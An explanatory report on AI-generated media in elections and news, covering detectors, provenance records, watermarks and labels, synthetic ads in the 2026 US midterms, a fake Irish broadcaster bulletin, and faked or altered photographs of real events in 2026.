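# Synthetic media in elections and news: can the public verify what it sees, and do provenance and labels help?

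## What synthetic media, provenance and labels are

Synthetic media are images, video or audio that AI has generated or substantially altered. Political campaigns, governments and anonymous accounts now publish such material alongside ordinary photographs and recordings. Many people come across it in a social media feed, where they have little to judge it by except the picture and a line of text. Technology companies and lawmakers have responded with several measures. Some record a file's provenance, meaning where it came from and what changes people or software have made to it. Others add a label, a notice such as "AI-generated" that the viewer can see.

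### Synthetic media and deepfakes

Some definitions also cover text, including the one in *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey of technical methods by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). But there is a good reason to treat pictures and recordings separately. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) observe that people who worry about AI-written text tend to fear that it will arouse less suspicion than older kinds of fake news. With images, the fear is that a picture will look like evidence of an event that never happened.

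A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person, place or event falsely and could pass for authentic. A synthetic cartoon of a senator is not a deepfake if nobody would take it for authentic, and neither is a generated portrait of a person who does not exist, because it misrepresents no one in particular. The EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, similarly defines deepfakes as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio and video that resemble real people, objects, places, organisations or events and that a person would wrongly take for authentic or truthful. Zolynski (2026), in *Deepfakes and Transparency Obligations*, calls this definition very comprehensive because it covers much more than faked people. An invented missile strike on a real street can be a deepfake, as can an invented speech by a real minister.

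Earlier deepfakes mostly altered existing footage. NIST describes the identity swap, which replaces one person's face with another's, and the expression swap or "puppet master", which keeps the person but changes the movements of the mouth and face. Newer generators can create the whole scene, and they differ in what the user must supply.

A text-to-video generator makes a clip from a description the user types. Google's *Generate videos with Veo 3.1 in Gemini API* documents a model that produces eight-second clips with sound. One of its example prompts describes two people staring at a drawing on a wall by torchlight and includes the words each of them speaks. With an image-to-video generator, the user also supplies a picture, which the software animates. If the picture is a photograph of a real politician at a lectern, it already shows the face, the suit and the room, so the user only has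 to describe what happens next.

Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) made *DF26*, a test collection of AI videos of people speaking in public, from genuine videos. For text-to-video, they gave the generator a written description of the scene, and for image-to-video, they gave it the first frame of the recording. The two methods are now often available in one product. For example, the default model described in Google's *Video generation in the Gemini API* accepts text, images, audio and video together and lets the user revise the result in conversation.

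### Three questions about a clip

A viewer may want to know whether AI made a clip, where the clip came from, and whether the claim attached to it is true. People tend to treat these as one question, which causes a lot of confusion about labels and provenance.

Early in the 2026 war with Iran, a user on X posted a photograph of soldiers with their guns drawn and claimed in the caption that the Lebanese Army and Hezbollah had captured several towns in northern Israel. In *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation*, an article for the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, Tuquero (2026) traced the picture with a reverse-image search, which looks for earlier copies of an image online. Reuters had uploaded it in May 2023, and it showed Hezbollah members at a military exercise.

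AI did not make the picture, which came from an established news agency, but the caption was still false. A perfect AI detector would have correctly passed the photograph, and a signed record of its origin, if it had carried one, would also have been valid. The date in that record would have revealed the deception only to a viewer who opened the record and compared it with the caption.

AI-generated media can also accompany a true claim. For example, a campaign may use an AI-generated scene to illustrate a vote that an opponent really cast, and give the correct date.

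Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) stress in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study of the main technical methods, that a valid provenance record does not prove that the content is true, and that a viewer's trust in it has to rest on trust in whoever signed it. This limit matters in practice because images with misleading captions are so common, and measures aimed only at AI will not catch them. According to *COVE* (2025), a paper on automated fact-checking, images out of their original context are the most common form of misinformation that combines pictures and text.

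### Four families of response

Some measures use only the content itself. A detector is software that looks for traces in a file, such as shadows that do not match the lighting or statistical patterns that cameras and generators leave, and uses them to estimate whether the file is synthetic.

In signing at the source, a camera, an editing program or an AI tool attaches a manifest to a file. The manifest is a signed bundle of statements about the file's origin and edits, and later tampering invalidates the signature. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the open standard for these records, which the public knows as Content Credentials.

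A developer can also hide a watermark in the pixels or sound, where people do not notice it but a matching detector can read it. A fingerprint is a compact code that software computes from the content, without changing the file, and uses to search a database for near-copies.

The remaining family is the visible label. A label contains no evidence itself and is based on either a disclosure, which is a statement by the maker or publisher that they used AI, or what a platform has learned from a manifest, a watermark, a detector or a fact-checker.

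| Response | What it needs to work | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting from content | Training on material similar to the clip; a copy that compression and resizing have not degraded too far | Nobody at the point of creation; the detector's developer must keep updating it |
| Signing at the source | Secure signing keys; a manifest that stays with the file or that software can recover | Makers of cameras, editing software and AI tools; platforms that keep and display the record |
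| Hiding a watermark | A signal that survives copying and editing; access to the matching detector | The developer of the generator; whoever controls the detector |
| Showing a label | A sound basis for applying it; a viewer who notices and understands it | The maker who discloses AI use, or the platform that finds out |

People who set out to deceive will not cooperate, which weakens some of the four families more than others. Young and colleagues warn that malicious content from open-source models, which people can run and modify on their own computers, will carry no provenance record or watermark. They also expect sophisticated attackers to remove or undermine the marks on other files. Detectors can still be used in these cases because they don't depend on the maker's cooperation, but the same researchers hold that detectors can never be completely reliable. A missing mark therefore proves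 little, especially since most files, including genuine photographs, still have no signed record.

The AI Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. The provider is, roughly, the company that supplies an AI system, and the deployer is the person or body that uses it. The European Commission's text excludes personal, non-professional use from the meaning of "deployer", so the term does not cover a private individual who makes a clip for amusement.

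### False belief and false disbelief

Synthetic media can do harm by leading people to believe a fake or to disbelieve a genuine recording. The Iran war produced examples of both. Posts on X claimed that Iran had sunk the American aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, and a video appeared to show the ship. Tuquero reports that PolitiFact found no credible account of a sinking, and that genuine photographs of the carrier show a different pattern of lines from the one on the ship in the video. Another X account claimed that a New York Times picture of a huge crowd in Tehran was AI-generated, but a photojournalist had taken it.

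Some people benefit when the public doubts real recordings. A politician embarrassed by one may call it a fake, and researchers call the advantage gained this way the liar's dividend.

A measure against one of these harms can make the other worse. A detector, for example, usually gives each clip a score, and somebody has to choose the score above which a clip counts as synthetic. A lower cut-off catches more fakes but also flags more genuine recordings. Where genuine recordings far outnumber fakes, even a good detector may be wrong about most of the clips it flags. Suppose 100 clips out of 10,000 are synthetic and the detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It will flag 95 of the fakes and 495 of the 9,900 genuine recordings, so about five in six flags will be mistaken.

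Labels can have a similar effect, because viewers may take a notice about how something was made as a judgment of whether it is true. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two online experiments with 4,976 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. The label lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines whether they were true or false, and whether a human or an AI had written them. Readers benefit from trusting false headlines less, but the label also made true headlines less credible.

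Wittenberg and colleagues likewise found that every label they tested reduced belief in social media posts with AI-generated images. But journalists or fact-checkers had already judged all of those images misleading, so any fall in belief was an improvement, and the experiments could not have measured whether labels also reduce belief in accurate posts. Viewers also don't always infer that an image is false because AI made it. *It Works When It Works* reports two experiments on political images in which labels changed what people thought about how an image was made but had no effect on how true they thought it was.

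The absence of a label may also mislead. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* acknowledges that labelling all AI-generated media is not feasible. People who see labels on some items may trust the unlabelled ones more than they should. Where this implied truth effect occurs, labelling some fakes makes people less likely to believe those but more likely to believe the fakes left unlabelled.

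An accurate provenance record can still be used to deceive. Young and colleagues describe an attack in which someone uses an AI tool to make one insignificant edit to a genuine photograph. The tool then signs a record that correctly lists the use of AI. If a website shows only that the image is AI-generated or modified, without showing where the edit is, viewers may dismiss a picture of a real event.

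### Evidence that use is outpacing verification

Four kinds of evidence bear on whether the use of synthetic media has grown faster than the public's ability to check it: how far the material spreads, how well people can detect it, how well checking tools work, and how all this affects what people believe.

Figures on the spread of synthetic media can mislead. Much of the misleading imagery of the Iran war was old footage with new captions. Tuquero cites footage of a 2015 warehouse explosion in Tianjin, China, that X users linked to the war. Counting such clips together with AI-generated ones overstates AI's role. Counts also miss fakes that nobody has noticed, which biases them in the opposite direction. A large number of posts may also have reached very few people.

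In one test of detection ability, Shykula and colleagues showed people short, silent videos of a single person speaking. Participants correctly identified 52.6% of the synthetic videos, which is close to chance, and 76.0% of the real ones. At those rates, they would be right about 64% of the time on an equal mix of the two. In ordinary life, viewers also have the sound, the name of the account and other reports of the event, any of which might help them or mislead them further.

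The same researchers tested nine published detectors on the collection. They measured, in effect, how often a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "synthetic" score than a randomly chosen genuine video, so guessing would score 50%. The detectors scored between 44.0% and 69.7%. All nine were trained on an older collection of manipulated faces, which may explain much of the failure, and the result does not apply to every commercial product.

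A checking tool also needs more than accuracy to be useful. A viewer can ask Google's Gemini whether an image contains SynthID, Google's own watermark, but if the answer is no, another company's generator could still have made the image. Signed records help viewers only if the records stay intact from the camera or generator to the screen, and if viewers look at them.

Effects on belief are harder to establish than any of this. A fake may reach millions of people who recognise it as a joke or who already held the opinion it was meant to encourage. Viewers may also not notice that an image is synthetic but still reject its message because they distrust the account that posted it. Studies therefore have to measure what people believe about the event separately from how they think the picture was made. They also have to include genuine recordings, because a participant who believed nothing would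 get a perfect score on a test containing only fakes.

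## AI-generated campaign ads in the 2026 US midterms

In the US midterm elections of November 2026, candidates and political groups openly paid for synthetic ads on a large scale for the first time. A campaign ad normally names its sponsor, unlike a fake posted by an anonymous account on X, so viewers know whose interests it serves. They may still not know whether the politician shown really said the words. Researchers have a fairly good record of spending on these ads but a much poorer one of their effects on voters.

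### Counting the ads

The main count of AI-generated campaign ads comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University in Connecticut that tracks political advertising. The group found less than $50,000 of spending on such ads in the 2024 campaigns, according to Rogelberg's Fortune article *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). On 28 May, the group published its first figures for the 2026 cycle in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026). It had identified 33 AI-generated ads, with at least $19.7 million spent on them, and 20 of the 33 had first run since the beginning of April.

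By 4 September the list had grown to at least 164 ads and just under $80 million in spending, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) puts spending at $137 million up to 11 October. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports 220 ads in 34 states by then.

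| Count published | Ads identified | Spending | Share of ads from Republican or conservative sponsors | Share of ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 31% |
| 15 October | 220 | over $137 million | 81% | 27% |

The final figure in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), published after the election, comes from an article by Tuquero for the journalism institute Poynter. Deck also writes that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. That is hard to reconcile with the 81% share in mid-October, because reaching 90% would have required about 200 more ads, all of them Republican, in the last weeks of the campaign. The 90% may be the Republican share of spending, which was already 88% in October.

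The researchers found the ads by following news reports about AI ads, searching for ads that carried an AI disclaimer, and watching for deepfakes and other AI visuals while tracking ordinary advertising. They relied on estimates of each ad's cost from AdImpact, a company that monitors political advertising.

All of these methods miss some ads, because no federal law requires a disclaimer and a competent editor can use AI without leaving signs a researcher could spot. Michael Franz, who co-directs the project, said in May that his team could catch obvious deepfakes but missed subtler uses. His example of an obvious deepfake was an ad in the Maine governor's race that showed a Republican candidate holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back.

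The search also improved during the year, which makes the trend harder to interpret. In May the project's coders had only just begun to check ads for AI, so the list depended heavily on disclaimers and press reports. By September it also included ads that coders had flagged and the team had confirmed. Some of the growth from 33 ads to 164 must therefore come from better searching. The same change may explain part of the fall in disclosure, because a search that starts with disclaimers will find many ads that have them, and the share will drop once coders begin to find ads without them. Campaigns may have become less honest between May and October, but the table doesn't show that they did.

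The spending figures also include the full estimated spending on every ad that AI generated or enhanced, however small AI's part in it. Rogelberg notes that the uses ranged from replacing stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake, to imitating a candidate. So although the $137 million is too low as an estimate of spending on ads that used AI, it may be far too high as an estimate of spending on deepfakes.

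AdImpact put total spending on campaign ads at more than $10 billion in late October, according to Dale Leal's El País article *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026). Even the post-election figure of $187 million is less than 2% of that.

The party split in spending on AI ads is much wider than the split in ad spending overall. In Senate races between 28 September and 11 October, Republican candidates benefited from $267 million of ad spending and Democratic candidates from $196 million, a Republican share of about 58%. The Republican share of the money behind AI ads was 88%.

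Travis Ridout, another co-director of the project, offered Rogelberg an explanation. He said campaigns worry about how their own supporters will react to a new technique. Because Republican leaders, including President Trump, have strongly supported the AI industry, he said, Republican voters are more likely to respond neutrally or favourably to an AI ad. Greenwood cites a survey of political consultants in which more Republicans than Democrats reported using AI every day. But PolitiFact found AI videos from both parties in the Texas primaries.

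### Ken Paxton's synthetic opponent

The ad that drew the most comment came from Texas, where Republican state attorney general Ken Paxton ran for the US Senate against Democrat James Talarico. Paxton's campaign released a video in which an AI-generated Talarico sits at a desk and appears to rewrite the Book of Genesis so that God is nonbinary, is not a Christian, and created six genders.

In Dale Leal's description, the synthetic Talarico begins writing with a pen and ends by drawing his own face, wearing a crown, in crayon on an open Bible. The face and voice seem real, although the situation is absurd. After 20 seconds a notice appears at the bottom of the screen: "Certain video content in this ad was generated with artificial intelligence."

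Reporters described the speech quite differently. Dale Leal writes that the ad quotes remarks Talarico did make, while Rogelberg calls it a fabricated monologue. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) gives the most precise account, reporting that the ad combined real remarks about biological sex, God and Christianity, altered some of the wording and sometimes removed the context. Ordinary viewers can hardly be expected to work out from the video what Talarico had said when professional journalists came away with such different impressions of it.

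Viewers can easily tell that the pictures are synthetic. The crayon is a strong hint, and the notice confirms it for anyone still watching after 20 seconds.

Noticing the changed wording is much harder. The viewer would have to know when and where Talarico made the original remarks, find a recording or transcript, and compare it with the ad line by line. For example, Axios describes the original remarks as being about biological sex, whereas the synthetic Talarico talks about genders. Many people would consider a claim about six sexes different from one about six genders, but viewers can't tell from the sound or picture that the word was changed.

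The missing context is even harder to spot, because the viewer has to realise that there was more to read. Someone who found one of the original sentences might conclude that the quotation was genuine and stop there. To judge it fairly, they would need to read the surrounding passage and know which neighbouring sentences in the ad came from elsewhere.

The notice is accurate, but it doesn't help with either problem. Because it refers only to "video content", a viewer could reasonably conclude that the words were Talarico's and only the pictures were AI-generated. Detectors and provenance records wouldn't separate Talarico's words from those of Paxton's campaign either. Showing the exact quotations on screen, each with a date and source, would have been more useful.

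Politicians quoted each other out of context long before AI. But in an attack ad made from real footage, the politician spoke every word in the clip, and when an editor joins two speeches, viewers can often see the cut or notice that the room has changed. A video generator, by contrast, can present reworded and rearranged text as one continuous speech, with a suitable expression on the speaker's face.

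An earlier ad about Talarico raised a related problem even without any rewording. The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us* describes the video, in which the Senate Republicans' campaign arm drew on his old tweets and had a fake Talarico speak. In a report carried by KEYT, a Californian television station, digital forensics expert Hany Farid argued that even if the tweets were real, seeing the candidate read them "lands differently" and could reasonably count as deceptive. This seems right, because a tweet has no tone of voice. Whoever makes the video has to choose one, which can make a serious remark sound smug or a joke sound sinister.

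Farid also missed the AI notice the first time he watched. It was in small, faint type in the bottom right-hand corner, and he doubted that people scrolling through X or YouTube would see it.

### Invented scenes and obvious cartoons

Other ads invented the event as well as the performance. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) collects examples from several states. In Michigan, an ad from a group called Front Line Action showed the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed in a fabricated family photograph with the podcaster Hasan Piker and four women in niqabs. Another scene showed him playing a board game that included a "Death to America" card. The group said the ad was based on El-Sayed's public statements and on documented records about him and his associates. The ad disclosed its use of AI both in writing and aloud, which was more than most ads did.

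In Georgia, the Senate Leadership Fund, a group aligned with Senate Republicans, ran AI-generated ads that showed the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments, a joke about his campaign's reported spending on hair and makeup. The ads had no AI notice, and Georgia law doesn't require one.

Other ads are clearly not real footage. The campaign of Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, released one in which the Tooth Fairy can't afford to leave money for children because the state has become so expensive. Axios describes ads for Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, as closer to memes than to deepfakes. The Bulwark reports that a group called Citizens for Sanity depicted Talarico as Maria von Trapp from *The Sound of Music*, singing about changing children's gender.

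Viewers of a cartoonish ad know that they are watching the sponsor's opinion, much as they do with a newspaper cartoon. They don't need a detector or a provenance record to know that a scene with the Tooth Fairy is made up. The ad can still be unfair, and its claim about the opponent can be false.

Paxton's ad belongs partly in each group, because the scene is cartoonish but the speech can pass for a set of real quotations. A viewer may laugh at the crayon, think they have seen through the ad, and still come away with a false idea of what Talarico said. So whether an ad as a whole "looks real" is not a very good test of whether it deceives. This matters in practice because many states that require disclosure treat clear satire more leniently. In New York, Democrats asked election officials to investigate one of the Republican campaign's AI ads for lacking a label, and the Republican candidate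 replied that it was satire.

### Did the ads change votes?

Talarico won the election, and NPR's post-election account said that AI ads had not swayed voters. His victory is consistent with that view but is weak evidence for it, because measuring the ads' effect would require knowing how he would have done without them. A candidate who wins by four points after being targeted by a series of deepfakes might otherwise have won by six, in which case the deepfakes worked even though he won, or by two, in which case they backfired. The result alone doesn't show which of these happened, or whether the ads had any effect.

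Texas is an especially poor place to look for the answer. The Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026) reports that advertisers spent over $112 million on the Senate race there between 8 and 27 September, with 82.5% coming from outside groups and almost nothing from Paxton himself. His campaign's deepfake of Talarico therefore probably reached many of its viewers through social media and news coverage, where reporters often explained that it was fake. Voters also saw AI ads from other groups and a lot of conventional advertising.

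Paxton also had weaknesses. Dale Leal's article links to a September report in El País that Republicans were calling Paxton's nomination a mistake and expected to lose the seat.

Comparing many races wouldn't solve the problem either. Sponsors are likely to spend the most on attack ads where they think an opponent might win. Candidates targeted by deepfakes could then do better than average simply because strong candidates attract more attacks.

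A proper test would assign viewers to different ads at random. One group could see the synthetic Talarico, another could hear a narrator read the same altered quotations, a third could watch his genuine remarks in full, and a fourth could see an unrelated ad. Comparing the first two groups would show what the synthetic performance adds to the altered quotations. Researchers would need to ask separately what viewers think Talarico said, how they feel about him and how they intend to vote, and preferably ask again some weeks later.

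A study at Utah Valley University found that deepfakes could sway opinion as effectively as real media and received equal or higher credibility scores, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. This is evidence against the idea that synthetic speech is inherently less persuasive. But the comparison with real media doesn't show how large either effect is in an election. If a genuine clip of a politician changes very few votes, an equally persuasive deepfake will also change very few.

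The Express Tribune (2026) reports that strategists and experts thought the ads appeared effective. It cites a 2025 study in the *Journal of Creative Communications*, which found that people struggle to identify deepfake videos and that this kind of misinformation affects their opinions. An effect on opinion is a reason to take the ads seriously, but it does not show that they change votes. Many voters have chosen a party long before they see an ad, and they see it among many others. Strategists who sell or commission such ads also have an interest in believing they work.

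AI-generated attack ads may provoke a backlash. Greenwood reports a poll in which 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Axios that Paxton might have done better to present the quotations on their own, since both left and right distrust AI. The Bulwark's opinion piece *How to Counter the GOP’s AI Psyops* argued that the earlier video of Talarico's tweets gave him a chance to stand by his words and explain his values. But voters who disapprove of a tactic in a poll may still vote for a candidate who uses it, especially if they prefer that candidate on other grounds.

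Two weeks after the election, Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, still listed effectiveness among the fundamental questions about AI in elections. For ads, that question still seems open. AI-generated ads plausibly had a small effect on votes, since they received so little of the total budget, but nobody has demonstrated this from the midterm results.

Several of the people most worried about AI ads are concerned about trust rather than votes. Nate Persily, who co-directs the Stanford Law AI Initiative, told Axios that he worries less about synthetic media duping people than about dishonest people being able to dismiss genuine material as a deepfake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Ridout similarly fears that voters may decide they can't know what to believe and so believe nothing.

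Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, says that an ad's emotional effect can persist even when voters recognise it as synthetic. Someone who has watched a politician do something repulsive in a synthetic ad may still dislike him a little, even knowing that he never did it. If she is right, a clear label could correct what viewers believe about the video but leave much of the damage in place.

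The candidate also has to decide whether to respond. The Bulwark describes how Talarico's campaign had to choose between condemning the *Sound of Music* ad, which would draw more attention to it, and ignoring it, which might let it spread unanswered. Ridout expects candidates to spend more time correcting misinformation and less explaining their own plans. They lose that time whether or not the ad changes any votes.

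These concerns could be valid even if the ads had little effect on the 2026 results. An ad could change no votes in Texas and still make viewers a little less willing to believe the next genuine recording of a politician. To test Persily's worry, researchers would need to show people synthetic ads, then real recordings, and measure whether seeing the ads made people more likely to reject the recordings.

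## Fake broadcasts and altered photographs in the news

Viewers usually trust a news bulletin or press photograph more than a campaign ad, which they can discount as the work of an interested party. People who make synthetic media can exploit that trust by copying the look of news.

These fakes differ in how much of them is real. In an invention, AI creates a scene that no camera recorded. In an alteration, somebody deliberately changes what a real photograph shows. In an enhancement, somebody may only want to sharpen a real recording, but the software makes up detail to do so. A search for news of the event will expose some inventions, but it will seem to confirm an enhanced picture because the event happened.

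### The fake RTÉ bulletin

On the Tuesday night before Ireland's presidential election on Friday 24 October 2025, a video imitating a news bulletin from the national broadcaster, RTÉ, appeared on Facebook. The Irish Times (2025) reports that a synthetic copy of the newsreader Sharon Ní Bheoláin announced that Catherine Connolly, the independent candidate who led the polls, had withdrawn. A synthetic Connolly confirmed it, and a supporter in a fake crowd called out "No, Catherine." A copy of RTÉ's political correspondent then said that Friday's election was cancelled and that Connolly's rival, Heather Humphreys, would become president automatically.

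The story was more plausible than it may sound because another candidate, Jim Gavin, had pulled out on 5 October. But viewers could also have used his case to spot the fake. Irish law did not let a candidate withdraw so late, according to ODIHR (2026), the election-observation office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Gavin's name stayed on the ballot and the election went ahead, so Connolly's departure could not have cancelled it either.

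Aidan O'Brien, who studies deepfakes at the Irish hub of the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), thought the video was far better than any other he saw during the campaign. In RTÉ's *Fresh AI concerns after quality of election deepfake*, he points out that the makers mixed genuine footage with AI-generated footage and got the studio set and graphics right. The synthetic journalists also pronounced Irish names correctly, which he took as a sign that someone who knew the country's politics and media had made it. The head of Ireland's Electoral Commission, Art O'Leary, said a month later that he didn't know where it came from.

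The account that posted the clip was called "RTÉ News AI", and its page carried the description "NOT The Real RTE News!", according to The Journal's *Convincing AI-generated videos and images are flooding social media*. Its videos also had the name of Google's video generator, Veo, in tiny, semi-transparent letters in the bottom right corner. Yet Barry Scannell, a lawyer who sits on the Irish government's AI advisory council, found the clip so realistic that he searched other news sites for the story before he thought of looking at the account's Facebook page.

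O'Leary told a parliamentary committee that his staff spotted the video at 10.30pm, within minutes of its appearance, and alerted Facebook's owner, Meta, before midnight. The Irish Examiner's *Stopping deepfake videos from going viral is like 'whack-a-mole'* reports him as saying that Meta had suspended the account by the time people got out of bed. However, the Irish Times reports that the video was live for almost 12 hours and that Meta acted after another newspaper, the Irish Independent, contacted it.

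These accounts are hard to reconcile. A video that went up shortly before 10.30pm and stayed up for almost 12 hours would have come down at around ten in the morning. Either Meta acted later than O'Leary suggested or the video had been online for some time before his staff noticed it. RTÉ reports that it was already circulating while Connolly took part in that night's televised debate, but *EDMO Ireland comments on AI-generated election disinformation* (Culloty, 2025) places it after the debate.

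*Irish Presidential Election 2025* (2025), by ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, notes that YouTube's copy of the video carried an AI label and Facebook's did not. YouTube's copy was still up on Wednesday morning, but YouTube later removed the whole channel. X left the video up and said it would label the posts as manipulated media.

Estimates of the audience also vary. The Irish Times reports almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares, but The Journal's *Connolly slams 'malicious' AI-generated deepfake claiming she dropped out of Presidential race* reports more than 160,000 views on Facebook alone. Ireland had about 3.6 million registered voters, so the higher figure would be less than 5% of the electorate even if every view came from a different Irish voter. RTÉ's *AI-generated deepfake videos target presidential election* found that some commenters on the account's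 videos seemed to believe them and others did not.

Connolly issued a statement that she was "absolutely still a candidate", and the real RTÉ had no such story, so exposing the video took no forensic analysis. An ordinary viewer could have checked the claim alone in a minute or two, as Scannell did. He still depended on journalists, because finding no reports is evidence against a claim only if reporters would have covered the event. The method is also weaker in the first minutes after a surprising announcement, when other sites might not yet have reported a true story.

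Connolly won 63% of the valid first-preference votes, a record for an Irish presidential election, according to the BBC's *Connolly declared president of Ireland after landslide win*. In an opinion poll published the week before, 38% of voters supported her, 20% supported Humphreys and 5% supported Gavin. Connolly had about 60% among those who named one of the three, so her share did not visibly fall between the poll and the election.

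However, a false report that an election is cancelled would do most of its damage by keeping people at home, and vote shares are a poor measure of that. People fooled by the video on Tuesday night had more than two days to learn the truth before the polls opened, but they would have had only a few hours if it had appeared on Thursday night.

The removal also depended on Meta's willingness to cooperate. The Electoral Commission's legal powers over online disinformation had not come into force, so it used a voluntary arrangement with the platforms, according to ODIHR. Less prominent material often stayed up. *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?* (O'Brien and Culloty, 2026) reports that platforms acted on 13 of the 26 AI-generated items that EDMO Ireland flagged during the campaign. Facebook and Instagram acted on none of the five items flagged on their platforms.

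### Invented pictures of a real capture

On 3 January 2026, President Trump announced that American forces had captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The news was true, but his administration at first released no picture of Maduro in custody, and AI-generated ones circulated in the meantime. One widely shared image showed soldiers in fatigues leading him away from an aircraft. Posts on X and Facebook presented it as the first image of him in American custody, the news agency AFP reports in The Standard's *AI, outdated visuals fuel misinformation after Maduro's capture*. AFP estimates that the fake and misleading posts about the capture together drew millions of views.

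Viewers had to check the picture itself. They could not judge whether it was real by searching for news of the event, because every news site confirmed that American forces had captured Maduro.

Eurovision News Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* identified the images as synthetic before any official picture was available for comparison. Its journalists examined visual details and checked for Google's SynthID watermark, which showed that Google's AI had made some of the images.

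Genuine pictures then confirmed that the image was fake. Trump posted a photograph of Maduro in a grey tracksuit, and a White House account shared video of three officers escorting him in New York. SeeCheck's *THIS VIRAL IMAGE OF PRESIDENT MADURO’S ARREST IS AI-GENERATED* notes that his clothes in both differed from those in the fake. Tuquero (2026), in *After Nicolás Maduro’s capture, AI-generated images and videos go viral*, adds that an X user said he had used AI to create the picture of the soldiers. Her article came out on 5 January, two days after the capture.

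Viewers could have done much of this themselves. When the British fact-checking charity Full Fact ran some versions of the picture through Google's reverse-image search, the results page flagged them as "made with Google AI". The search is free and needs no expertise, but it worked only because the maker had used a Google product and the watermark had survived in those copies.

Other fakes contained mistakes visible without any tool. PolitiFact found that in TikTok clips of supposed celebrations in Venezuela, a girl vanishes from the background and the stars on several flags have the wrong shape or number. But a viewer would have had to watch the background closely or know the Venezuelan flag well to notice.

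An invented picture can add false information to a true story. In the authentic images, the agents holding Maduro were not in fatigues, so the fake picture misrepresented who had custody of him.

Another fake image looked like security-camera footage from Maduro's cell in Brooklyn. Media in Taiwan used it in articles reporting that he was suffering from extreme anxiety and an emotional breakdown. Annie Lab (2026), a fact-checking project in Hong Kong, confirmed with Google's detector that the image was AI-generated. Few readers had another way to learn about Maduro's state of mind, so the image may have looked like the best evidence available.

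Fact-checkers at Colombia Check had debunked the cell image in January, about two months before the Taiwanese articles. Their correction may never have reached the editors, who were on the other side of the world and probably worked in a different language. Despite the quick correction, the image could still pass for news wherever people hadn't seen the fact-check.

### The White House's altered arrest photograph

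On 22 January 2026, federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer who had helped lead a protest during a church service in St Paul, Minnesota. The protesters objected to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). One of its local officers was apparently a pastor at the church. That morning, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photograph of the arrest on X in which Levy Armstrong had a neutral expression. About 30 minutes later, the White House posted an altered version in which she was sobbing. Vice President JD Vance reposted it, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*.

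Futurism notes that the edit left her body, the agent beside her and the background unchanged. A columnist for The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) thought that the editor had also darkened her face. The caption called her a "far-left agitator" and accused her of orchestrating "church riots".

Journalists noticed the discrepancy the same day and put the two pictures side by side. The comparison proved that at least one was false, but not which one. Noem's version had come first, which strongly suggested that it was the original. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, Jordan Kushner, told The Intercept (2026) that he had been present and that she was calm and not crying. Levy Armstrong released her own video of the arrest the next day.

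The White House press office replied to CBS News about the picture with a link to a post in which a spokesman, Kaelan Dorr, had written, "The memes will continue." The White House did not defend the picture as accurate.

Technical tools contributed little. The Intercept reports that Google's watermark detector initially indicated that someone had manipulated the image with Google's AI, but later tests gave different results. Farid, the forensics expert, told CBS News that the editor had probably used AI, although it wasn't clear how. People could know the picture was false without establishing whether the editor had used AI. The deception would have been the same if a skilled person had painted the tears by hand.

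Dorr's defence would be more persuasive if people could recognise the image as a joke. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) contrasts it with the cartoonlike memes that the administration often shares. Unlike those memes, it looked like an ordinary news photograph and, as NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* notes, had no visible mark to indicate otherwise. It also showed a real defendant in a pending criminal case, and Kushner argued that it could prejudice potential jurors.

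Checking who posted something is less useful when the source is official. Ireland's Electoral Commission urged voters to ask who was telling them something and why. Asking who had posted the RTÉ video would have exposed it, but the real White House account posted the arrest photograph. A signed provenance record naming the White House as the publisher would have been accurate, and might have made the picture more convincing.

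A viewer who had seen both posts could have spotted the alteration without help, and many people replying on X said the image looked manipulated. The comparison was possible only because Noem had published the original. If the White House had held the only photograph, the public would have had only Kushner's account to weigh against the government's until Levy Armstrong's video came out a day later. Some people are arrested with no lawyer at the scene and nobody filming for them.

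### Enhanced pictures of the Minneapolis shootings

Two days after that arrest, federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse. Bystanders filmed the shooting, but the footage was grainy. Someone used AI to sharpen a single frame, producing what looked like a clear photograph of an agent pointing a gun at the back of Pretti's head.

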